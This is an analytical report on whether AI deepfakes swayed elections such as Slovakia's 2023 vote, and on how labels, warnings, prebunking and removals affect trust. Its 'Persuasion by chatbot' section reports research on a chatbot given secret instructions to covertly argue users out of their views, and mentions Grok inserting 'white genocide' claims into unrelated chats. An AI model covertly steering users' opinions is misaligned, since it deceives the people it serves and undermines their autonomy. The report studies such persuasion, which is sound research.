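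In the broader part of their rebuttal, De Nadal and Jančárik explain why Fico's message appealed to so many people. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Support for Russia had fallen after the invasion of Ukraine but recovered before the vote, and 69% of people believed that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment. Gyárfášova adds a domestic reason. The coalition elected in 2020 spent its term quarrelling in public, and all four of its parties lost more than half of their voters.

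This shows that Fico could have won without the clip, but not that the clip had no effect. Distrust of institutions helps explain Smer's vote, and it made a story about rigging the election easier to believe. De Nadal and Jančárik accept this, writing that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". They also doubt the common argument that false information reaches too few people to matter, because most studies behind it come from countries with higher trust in the news and researchers can't track private messages.

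In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi proposes that the recording mobilised disenchanted people who might not have voted, rather than converting Šimečka's supporters. Afifi asserts that AI-generated misinformation played a key role, but calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical because data were lacking in early 2024.

Turnout figures put a rough limit on that mechanism. Turnout rose from 65.8% in 2020 to 68.5% in 2023, which is about 118,000 people in an electorate of 4.4 million. If the clip had produced the entire rise and every extra voter had chosen Smer, the party would have gained fewer votes than its winning margin. The rise is a net figure, so the number of people who voted in 2023 but not in 2020 was larger. But most of them already had reasons to vote after three years of political chaos and a whole campaign, and the clip appeared only two days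 before the election. Mobilisation on a much smaller scale could still have helped SNS pass the parliamentary threshold, and the turnout figures do least to rule out this version of Afifi's argument.

### New Hampshire and races with small margins

The Biden robocall told people not to vote, so each supporter it kept at home would have reduced his lead by one vote. The Federal Communications Commission counted 9,581 calls, and Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes. Even if each call had kept a different Biden supporter at home, his lead would have shrunk by less than a fifth, so the robocall could not have changed the winner.

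It is unusually easy to study whether the call kept anyone from voting, because the telephone company's records list the numbers that received it and American voter files record who turned out. Researchers could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar registered Democrats who were not on Kramer's list. If about 5,000 people received the call, as Kramer said, the comparison could reliably detect a fall in turnout of about two percentage points, but not one of half a point. This comparison would not be a true experiment, because Kramer did not choose his list at random.

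The same call would have been more dangerous in a closer race. If it had kept 5% of recipients at home, about 480 fewer people would have voted, a trivial number in a national election but enough to decide many local ones. Beauty Begum, the Bangladeshi candidate whom a deepfake showed withdrawing, lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. If the deepfake had persuaded 1% of its viewers to switch from her to her opponent, it would have needed up to 150,000 viewers to account for that margin, or up to 30,000 if it had persuaded 5%.

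A fake withdrawal may well reach 5% more easily than a smear. A smear has to change what supporters think of the candidate, but Begum's supporters could still admire her and vote for someone else because they believed she was no longer standing. False claims that polling is over, or that voting in the primary uses up a person's vote in November, work in the same way. Evidence about how hard it is to change political opinions is therefore only a partial guide to the effects of procedural falsehoods. Officials can easily refute these falsehoods, but voters who don't hear the refutation have good reason to act on them.

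Stockwell warned in his evidence to Parliament that robocalls announcing invented polling-station closures could be used in marginal seats. Local contests have small margins, along with the less settled opinions and thinner fact-checking he also described, so they are the most plausible place for a fake to have changed a result in 2024, and also where researchers were least likely to detect it.

### Experiments with political deepfakes

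Experiments can estimate the effect of a fake on the people who see it, because researchers decide who sees it. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites the best-known example, by Dobber and colleagues, as showing that a deepfake can worsen opinions of the politician in it. Some of the 278 Dutch participants watched a doctored video in which a Christian Democrat leader appeared to joke about the crucifixion. They thought less of him afterwards than the control group did, but no less of his party, except in a small subgroup for whom the joke was especially offensive, religious Christians who had voted for the party before.

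That difference between the man and his party matters in elections like Slovakia's, where people vote for party lists. The result also suggests that a fake does the most damage among a politician's own supporters if it touches something they care about. But the sample was small and the subgroup was only a small part of it, so the finding needs to be replicated with more people.

Vaccari and Chadwick tested about 2,000 people in Britain using a deepfake of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to end up uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. An uncertain viewer is unlikely to switch sides because of one video, so the result implies that fewer people switch than the number of views would suggest.

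Both studies probably overstate the effect a video would have in a campaign. The researchers showed people a video that most would not otherwise have seen, and asked for their reactions immediately, before they could see a denial or other news. A lower opinion of a politician also does not necessarily change a vote. Simon and Altay cite studies finding that fact-checks reliably make people's factual beliefs more accurate but barely change how they feel about a candidate or how they intend to vote. Acquiring a false belief may often leave a person's vote unchanged too.

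The experiments could also understate the effect of a convincing deepfake released at a critical moment. Researchers have ethical reasons not to release a believable fake recording of a crime two days before a real election, and the deepfakes they used came from older, cruder tools than those available in 2024.

### What campaign messages usually achieve

Researchers know more about ordinary campaign messages, because campaigns let them choose at random who receives the messages. Simon and Altay rely heavily on these field experiments. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 of them in 2017 and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans choose in general elections. They then ran nine more, which also showed an average effect of zero.

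Larger studies have found tiny effects. Aggarwal and colleagues followed an eight-month social media campaign against Donald Trump in 2020, aimed at two million voters whom the organisers thought persuadable. About 1.7 million of them were in the group that received the advertisements, an average of 754 each. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump. With a 0.4-point effect, a campaign that changed only turnout would need to reach 37 million people, more than eight times Slovakia's electorate, to shift the result by Slovakia's margin.

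Allcott and colleagues instead removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the same election. They detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or how favourably people saw the candidates. Commercial advertising is not much more effective. In a review of several hundred estimates, raising an advertising budget by 1% increased sales by about 0.1%.

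A fake could be more persuasive than an advertisement because it does not look like an attempt to persuade, it appears to contain news, and its claim can be far more shocking than anything a campaign could legally say. But it lacks a campaign's budget for repetition. People tend to believe claims they have heard several times, though this effect disappears if they distrust the source, and repeating Trump's false statements made Democrats believe them less.

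The best evidence that online content can influence people politically is *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections. The researchers asked participants to follow particular social media creators, and the participants' policy preferences moved to the left, even when they did not regard the creators' content as political. Most participants guessed that the study was about creators' influence, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers found matching changes in what participants watched, which causes they chose for donations and whether official records showed that they voted.

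Those participants changed through regular contact with someone they had come to like or trust, which a fake from an unknown account does not offer. A fake would be more persuasive if a trusted person shared it, as Harabin and Marček did in Slovakia, but their followers were mostly people who already opposed Šimečka.

### Whether the effect was overestimated

Simon and Altay use this research to argue that people overestimated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections. They reason that AI-generated falsehoods can change an election only if AI increases the supply of falsehoods, the extra falsehoods reach people, and those people find them persuasive. They accept the first step for the sake of argument and doubt the other two. Voters have little attention to spare, and those who consume the most false information usually seek it out because it supports what they already think. These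 people could already find plenty of it before generative AI.

They add that AI can improve a fake's quality, but that this does little to make it more convincing without a trusted source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. They also cite an analysis of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at recognising false news and erred mainly by doubting true news.

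*Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, the effect would have shown in the gap between polls and results or in unusual turnout. It concludes that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. Stockwell similarly found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected results that year. One of his reasons was that most people who saw such material already agreed with it.

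Critics can reply that any effect would be hard to detect. A survey comparing 1,000 people who saw a fake with 1,000 who didn't can reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in how they voted. Detecting a half-point difference would take more than 150,000 people in each group. Even then, the groups would differ in other ways, because people who follow Harabin on Telegram were unlikely to vote for Šimečka before they heard the fake. Comparing polls with results is no more sensitive. Focus missed Progressive Slovakia's share by five and a half points on election day, so ordinary polling error would have hidden a one-point effect.

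A lack of evidence is a reason to doubt an effect only if a search would probably have found it. The record of 2024 is therefore strong evidence that no fake moved a national vote by five or ten points, but very weak evidence that none moved one by half a point. It is hardly evidence at all about council seats and mayoralties where nobody was looking for an effect. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI-generated content could matter more where few other messages circulate, which is the case in many local races.

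Averages can also hide the rare fake that sways voters. Canadian researchers found that most deepfakes in the country's 2025 election reached small audiences, but they also warned about the occasional plausible one. Hundreds of ignored fakes and one that decided a mayoral election would produce an average effect close to zero, but an electoral authority would still have to worry about the one that worked.

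None of this is evidence that fakes changed results, but Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025) reported officials and experts as saying that AI had "begun to have an impact on election results", and linked it to far-right gains in Germany, Poland and Portugal. The presence of fakes and far-right gains in the same countries does not show that one caused the other, and far-right parties may simply have been readier to use the technology. Anyone who claims that fakes changed a particular election's result should be able to give at least rough values for R, s and M.

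Officials would need better data to judge whether synthetic media changed votes or turnout. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) argues that making good policy is extremely difficult without a way to measure the technology's material effects. For a fake in an election, the most useful figure would be how many different people saw it in each region. Platforms have this figure, and researchers could use it to compare places where a fake spread widely with similar places where it did not. They could then at least rule out effects above a certain size.

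### Persuasion by chatbot

A chatbot can persuade people by answering their objections one by one, without imitating anyone or inventing anything, whereas a deepfake depends on people believing that one false event happened. Experiments show that chatbots can be very persuasive, so evidence that deepfakes moved few voters does not show that AI in general cannot move many.

In one study from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI had already outperformed ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

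The researchers also measured real donations to charity. Compared with a control group, canvassers increased giving by 6.6 percentage points and AI increased it by an estimated 16.6 to 26 points. Afterwards, people rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven qualities the researchers thought might prompt a gift, including emotional appeal and information about what a donation would achieve. However, the canvassers were working in writing, without the voice, face and presence they usually relied on.

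These later results undercut Simon and Altay's July 2025 claim that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. They also doubted that many people would sit through a political conversation with a machine unless paid, and that doubt has held up much better.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the eight-week experiment. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used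 an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

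After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert chatbot's group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. They had chosen basic income because it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. A chatbot promoting a particular candidate would normally have fewer opportunities to raise its subject.

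In a side experiment, paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. Their opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. Covert persuasion worked much better when people were discussing the subject, so the wording of the secret instructions probably does not explain the weaker effect in the main experiment.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. They also conclude that a company that wanted to change many minds would have to argue openly, which customers would notice and regulators could address more easily. In May 2025, in an early example of clumsy steering, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed at once.

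The effect on an election depends heavily on how many people can be drawn into conversation. If an open conversation could shift 21% of people from one party to another, as it did on basic income, 352,000 conversations would be enough to overturn a margin as large as Slovakia's. If the shift were one percentage point, as with the covert chatbot, it would take 7.4 million users, more than the country's whole electorate. Neither figure is a forecast, because most people care far less about basic income than about whom they vote for, and their opinions on it are easier to change.

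Even a small effect could matter with enough users. If 1% of a million users switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 20,000 votes, more than the margin in many national elections. Eight weeks of covert argument may have shifted 1% of voters, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that from no effect.

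## Which responses preserved trust

Synthetic media could damage an election without changing a single vote if it led people to doubt the result. The word "trust" covers three different attitudes here, and a response can strengthen one while weakening another:

- Confidence in the count is the belief that officials counted the votes honestly.
- Trust in the electoral authority is the belief that the body in charge is competent and impartial.
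- Belief in recordings is a willingness to accept genuine audio and video as evidence.

Some voters may distrust every online clip but still accept the result, while others may believe the clips but think the commission favours the government. Deleting a fake could protect the first group from further confusion and confirm the second group's suspicions.

### What British voters said

According to the UK government's *Electoral Commission's reports on the 2024 elections* (2025), 83% of the public had high confidence in the elections and 87% believed they were free from fraud and abuse, a marked increase since 2019.

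People were much less happy with the information they received during the campaign. The Electoral Commission's *Response to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee call for evidence* reports a survey in which 61% said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies and 52% about candidates. Only 5% thought the response to false information around elections was sufficient, while 76% thought it was inadequate. Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* cites an Ofcom survey which found that 60% had seen false or misleading election material in the previous week. It also found that 56% were concerned about the effect of deepfakes, but 46% were not sure whether they had seen one.

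In the Commission's survey, only 18% did not know whether they had seen a deepfake. The two surveys may have worded the question or the answer options differently, so neither figure precisely measures how confused people were.

The government credited the rise in confidence since 2019 to people working on elections. It is hard to credit any of the rise to the response to synthetic media, because the Commission had few powers over fakes. The requirement to show identification at polling stations in Great Britain, which applied in 2024 but not in 2019, may also have reassured some people about fraud.

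The Commission's survey also asked who should have the main responsibility for tackling false information about elections. Ofcom was the choice of 28%, the government of 26%, the Commission of 18% and social media platforms of only 8%. These answers don't measure trust in the Commission, because someone may trust it to run elections well and still want a media regulator to deal with videos.

The Demos poll is more recent, taken just before the May 2026 elections. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes it as an online survey of 2,005 adults from 30 April to 6 May. In the poll, 30% had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a politician, and 43% were not confident that they could spot a deepfake, according to Newswav's *UK faces 'democratic emergency' as 16 million see political deepfakes online*. Donald Trump was among the people depicted, so some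 of this content may have had little to do with the British elections. The poll also ended the day before the vote, so it could not ask whether people accepted the results.

### The effect of winning and losing

After an election, the winner's supporters usually become more confident in the count and the loser's supporters less confident. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) cites American figures from 2020, when confidence in the national vote count rose from 61% to 88% among Trump's opponents and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters. If the two groups were the same size, average confidence would have fallen by only half a point, from 58.5% to 58%, so a survey that published only the average would have hidden the 28-point drop among Trump's supporters.

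Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, surveyed registered American voters just before the November 2024 election and again the following week. Before the vote, Democrats rated their confidence in the national election at 8.4 out of 10, independents at 6.8 and Republicans at 5.8. In the researchers' statistical model, being a Republican was associated with slightly lower confidence before the result and much higher confidence afterwards, a swing of about one point. By comparison, the prebunking messages they tested raised confidence by 0.16 points.

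The swing in trust after an election result can hide the effect of anything an electoral authority does, because an ordinary survey cannot separate a small improvement from this much larger change. Experiments are better protected, because random assignment puts similar numbers of supporters of the winning and losing sides in each group. But they cannot measure any gain among winners who already give the highest score. In Carey and colleagues' first experiment, 46% of participants gave the most confident answer about the 2020 count before they read anything.

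The losing side's confidence is therefore the more useful measure, preferably with the same people surveyed before and after the vote. Britain's 83% covers the whole public, so it does not measure how Conservative voters felt after their party lost power.

### Explaining how elections work

In October and November 2022, Carey and colleagues tested two ways of answering claims of election fraud on about 3,800 Americans, whom they randomly divided into three groups. One group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's fraud claims, and who might be persuasive because they were speaking against their own side's interest. Another read a prebunking message, which warned readers that others might try to mislead them and then described how officials protect elections. The control group read about something unrelated.

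The researchers repeated the experiment in Brazil in February 2023, four months after President Jair Bolsonaro lost re-election. This time the statements came mostly from Bolsonaro's allies, and the prebunking text came from the Superior Electoral Court.

| | Control group | Read statements from the loser's side | Read prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who accepted that Biden won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
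| Republicans who accepted it | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazilians confident in the 2022 result | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Bolsonaro's warmest supporters who were confident in it | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

The messages often had the largest effects on the people most inclined to believe in fraud, but more than 70% of Bolsonaro's warmest supporters still lacked confidence after reading them. On the full rating scales, prebunking did better than the statements in Brazil on four of the six measures of confidence and fraud, although the statements look slightly better in these percentages.

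The paper reports that both messages reduced belief in false claims among Bolsonaro supporters in Brazil, but its figures are 54.1% and 55.0% for the two messages and 39.7% for the control group. The numbers are probably in the wrong order, with 39.7% belonging to the prebunking group.

When the researchers questioned the Americans again in December and January, they could no longer detect most effects of the Republican statements, but prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud.

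Another American experiment, in January 2023, tested whether prebunking needs to begin with a warning about deception. The message significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and fraud without the warning, and none with it. The two versions differed significantly from each other on only one measure, so this does not prove that the warning did harm. Both reduced belief in false statements, from 19.5% in the control group to 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it. The useful part seems to be the information about how elections work.

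Linegar and colleagues tested a similar approach in the last days of the 2024 campaign. They used AI to write prebunking material on either electoral fraud or errors in voter lists, and gave it to participants as an article or through a chatbot. Everyone then read real published articles that spread rumours on the same subject. On a 0-to-10 scale, prebunking reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points after the election. It also reduced belief in rumours on the other subject by nearly half a point, and most of that reduction lasted. The chatbot was not clearly more effective than the article, which would be much cheaper for an election office to provide.

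The increase in confidence in the national election, by contrast, was no longer distinguishable from zero after the vote. Voters' reactions to their side winning or losing may have hidden it, or it may have faded, and the experiment cannot show which. People's confidence that officials would count their own ballots, or those in their county, did not change significantly even at first, perhaps because the rumours were about national problems.

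Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* questioned how well Carey and colleagues' results would carry over to real campaigns. Researchers pay participants to read a message that most voters would never open. Britain's Electoral Commission found in 2024 that few people read its guidance.

Advertising can reach far more people, but they may not remember it. Before the 2024 European elections, a campaign by Google and the non-profit Moonshot showed more than 120 million YouTube users prebunking videos that explained scapegoating, taking information out of context and discrediting opponents with personal attacks. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested those videos about three months later on 19,735 people aged 45 or over. The control group watched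 highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

People who watched a prebunking video became slightly better at recognising manipulative posts, by 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Only about 3% of them remembered having seen the video before, but the campaign had advertised in only five of the 12 countries. The study measured how well people spotted manipulation, which is different from confidence in an election.

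All these messages answered written claims or explained general techniques of manipulation. They are more relevant to falsehoods about the voting process, such as the claim that hackers had broken into Brazil's ballot boxes, than to a recording of a candidate apparently confessing to a crime. Explaining how officials count votes does not rebut such a recording.

### What a label costs the candidate

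India and several American states require parties to label synthetic media in campaigns. Experiments suggest that obeying such a rule lowers voters' opinion of the candidate.

Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people adverts for invented candidates, as Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). AI labels hurt candidates who ran attack adverts more than the candidates they attacked, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Participants from both parties still wanted a label whenever an advert used AI, even for something harmless.

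The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation produced two versions of an advert for an imaginary mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one made without AI. Some viewers saw each version with a label saying that AI had manipulated or generated it. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the label appeared, even on the advert made without AI. Larger type reduced trust further, while many viewers missed the label in smaller type. The association's members make campaign adverts and have an interest in weaker rules, but other research supports the main finding. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or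 compulsory.

This penalty gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. A candidate who labels a speech as AI-translated may lose support, while a rival who says nothing loses none unless somebody finds out. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) presents evidence that campaigns are using more AI and not always disclosing it. Nearly all the American state laws it reviews require labels only on "materially deceptive" content, which may make the penalty worse because voters who see a label have good reason to suspect deception.

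Labels have a less worrying effect on the audience. In a nationally representative experiment about universal basic income, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made people rate content as less accurate but changed neither their support for the policy nor their general distrust. However, the label can also make people doubt accurate information. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that policy messages labelled as AI-generated were about as persuasive as others, although 94.6% of the participants who were told who had written a message believed what they were told. Labels may therefore satisfy voters who want to know how an advert was made, but they do little to make it less persuasive.

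*Unspectacular Feed* reports that labeling a post only as AI-generated has little effect on whether people intend to engage with it, and that labels describing the potential harm are better at discouraging people from sharing falsehoods.

### Warning that a video is fake

A warning goes further than a label by telling viewers not to believe a recording. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested how much a deepfake still influences viewers after such a warning. In the main experiment, 275 Americans watched a secretly filmed conversation in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before watching, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that somebody had identified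 this video as a deepfake.

The researchers counted how many people thought the official was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a control group that watched a version with the confession obscured by noise. So the specific warning helped a lot, but nearly half the people who read it still relied on the fake, partly because some did not believe the warning. Yet in an earlier experiment with the same deepfake, 53.8% of those who accepted that it was fake still used it as evidence of guilt.

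The groups in the main experiment had only 34 to 48 people, so each percentage is imprecise. The fictional setting may also have confused people, who could reasonably think the official in the story was corrupt even if that video of him was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task could explain some of the result.

A larger study makes it less likely that this explanation accounts for everything. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a report of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning greatly reduced the video's influence, but people who had read the warning still thought the politician guiltier than those who had never seen the video. Contrary to the researchers'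 expectations, viewers believed the witness slightly more when she had an Indian accent than a British one.

Corrections have a similar weakness. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage largely faded within a week. That would protect a candidate targeted a month before the vote, but it would not have helped Michal Šimečka, who was targeted two days before.

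When the researchers told people that the genuine video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8% (bottom row of the table). An electoral authority that wrongly declares a recording fake would therefore considerably help a guilty politician. Clark and Lewandowsky advise officials to be certain before they label a video.

### Removal

Removing a fake can prevent damage that warnings only reduce, because people who never see it don't need to be corrected. But removal can also lower trust in the authority if people hear about it and suspect the authority's motives. The experiments on messages, labels and warnings did not test this.

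Brazil's Superior Electoral Court could order rapid removals during the 2022 election, but Carey and colleagues' survey cannot show how these affected trust. Four months after the election, only 56.6% of the survey's control group were confident in the result, and only 20% of Bolsonaro's warmest supporters were. The removals may have prevented even lower confidence, or they may have persuaded his supporters that the court was against them. Bolsonaro had also spent the campaign attacking the voting machines, which may have lowered confidence.

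Confidence in elections was much higher in Britain than in Brazil in 2024, although Britain's Electoral Commission could not order content removed. A country can therefore have a trusted election without that power, but Britain and Brazil differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that the power would reduce trust.

Researchers could test part of the question in a survey experiment. They would tell some participants that the electoral authority had deleted a fake that hurt a candidate those participants opposed, tell others that it had deleted one that hurt their own candidate, and tell a third group nothing. They could also vary whether the authority published its reasons. Differences in trust between the groups would help a commission decide how to announce its removals. To measure how removal affects belief in the fake, a platform would have to hide a post from randomly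 chosen users and survey them afterwards.

### Politicians who dismiss genuine recordings

Officials who warn about fakes may also help politicians dismiss genuine evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such false dismissals work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read a report or watched a video about one of four real political scandals, then read an invented response from the politician. Some responses claimed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents for spreading falsehoods.

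When the scandal was reported in text, both kinds of claim won the politician more support than silence or an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial. The claims were mostly ineffective against video, though blaming opponents worked in one of the two video experiments. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can also benefit from falsely calling genuine video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, with the claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented statement that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and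 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The deepfake claim also made them more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

Comparing the lie with an apology probably overstates the lie's effect. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so part of the difference comes from the harm done by confessing. Doubts about the video explained only about a sixth of the total effect (0.20 of 1.22 points). The study did not test a plain denial or the absence of a response, and most participants were students. Still, it suggests that a video no longer guarantees that a politician's denial will fail.

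Politicians were dismissing genuine evidence as fake before AI made that easy. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos" from 2012. The same year, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. The public can also mistake genuine evidence for fake. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI-generated videos circulated that some people thought a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*.

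An authority could reduce this benefit by announcing when a disputed recording is genuine as well as when it is fake. But few commissions will want to confirm a damaging recording in the last week of a campaign, so independent fact-checkers are better placed to do it.

### Alarm about deepfakes

General warnings about deepfakes make people more suspicious without making them better at finding the fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% correctly picked out the single fake, little better than the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half thought more than one video was fake.

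Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning had a similar effect. It made people less willing to rely on the video, even when it was genuine, but no more likely to think they were watching a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings. The Slovak police issued this kind of warning in 2023.

The evidence does not show that alarm about deepfakes undermines trust more widely. Schiff and colleagues generally found that politicians' false claims did not reduce trust in the media, and Grohmann and colleagues also found no reduction. Participants in the German study who thought the video was fake did trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it already. In Britain, many people were concerned about deepfakes, but confidence in the vote count was high. But these short experiments and single surveys could easily have missed a slow decline over several elections.

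Campaigners and journalists can also overstate the problem. Cooke (2026) reported that around 16.5 million adults in the UK had seen political deepfakes in the month before the May elections, which Demos called a "democratic emergency". However, the poll's question also covered harmless AI content. Nobody has measured how such reports affect readers, but the experiments on general warnings suggest that the reports will make some people doubt genuine recordings.

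### How well each response has been tested

The public may never know when Britain's Electoral Commission privately warns a candidate or South Africa's commission reports a post to Meta, so these responses can preserve trust only by reducing the number of people who see or believe a fake. A prosecution is public, but it may come long after the election and, as in Steve Kramer's case, end in an acquittal.

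In the table, "cases only" means that officials have used a response with some success in real elections, but its effect on trust is unclear. "Untested" means that neither experiments nor well-documented cases show whether it helped.

| Response | Grade | Evidence on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining in advance how officials protect elections | Tested by experiment | Slightly raises confidence in the count; reduces belief in rumours for at least a week |
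| Statements from the losing candidate's own side | Tested by experiment | Raise confidence in the count; little evidence that the effect lasts |
| Warning that a particular recording is fake | Tested by experiment | Weakens the fake, but many people still rely on it; a mistaken warning discredits genuine evidence |
| General warning about deepfakes | Tested by experiment | Reduces reliance on genuine recordings too |
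| AI labels on campaign material | Tested by experiment | Reduce trust in the candidate who uses them; no sign of wider distrust |
| Fact-checking a politician's false claim that a recording is fake | Tested by experiment | Can eliminate the politician's gain |
| Correcting a procedural falsehood from official records | Cases only | Bucks County refuted a fake ballot video the same day |
| Ordering or requesting removal | Cases only | Can stop a fake from spreading; may make the authority look partisan |
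| Prosecuting or suing the people responsible | Cases only | Made telephone companies check their clients; came too late to reassure voters |
| Banning deepfakes in party campaigns | Untested | India has published too little about enforcement to judge |
| Monitoring with private warnings to candidates | Untested | Britain's pilot found ten serious fakes, but not whether the warnings helped |
| Voluntary agreements with platforms | Untested | Too little information on how companies handled reports |
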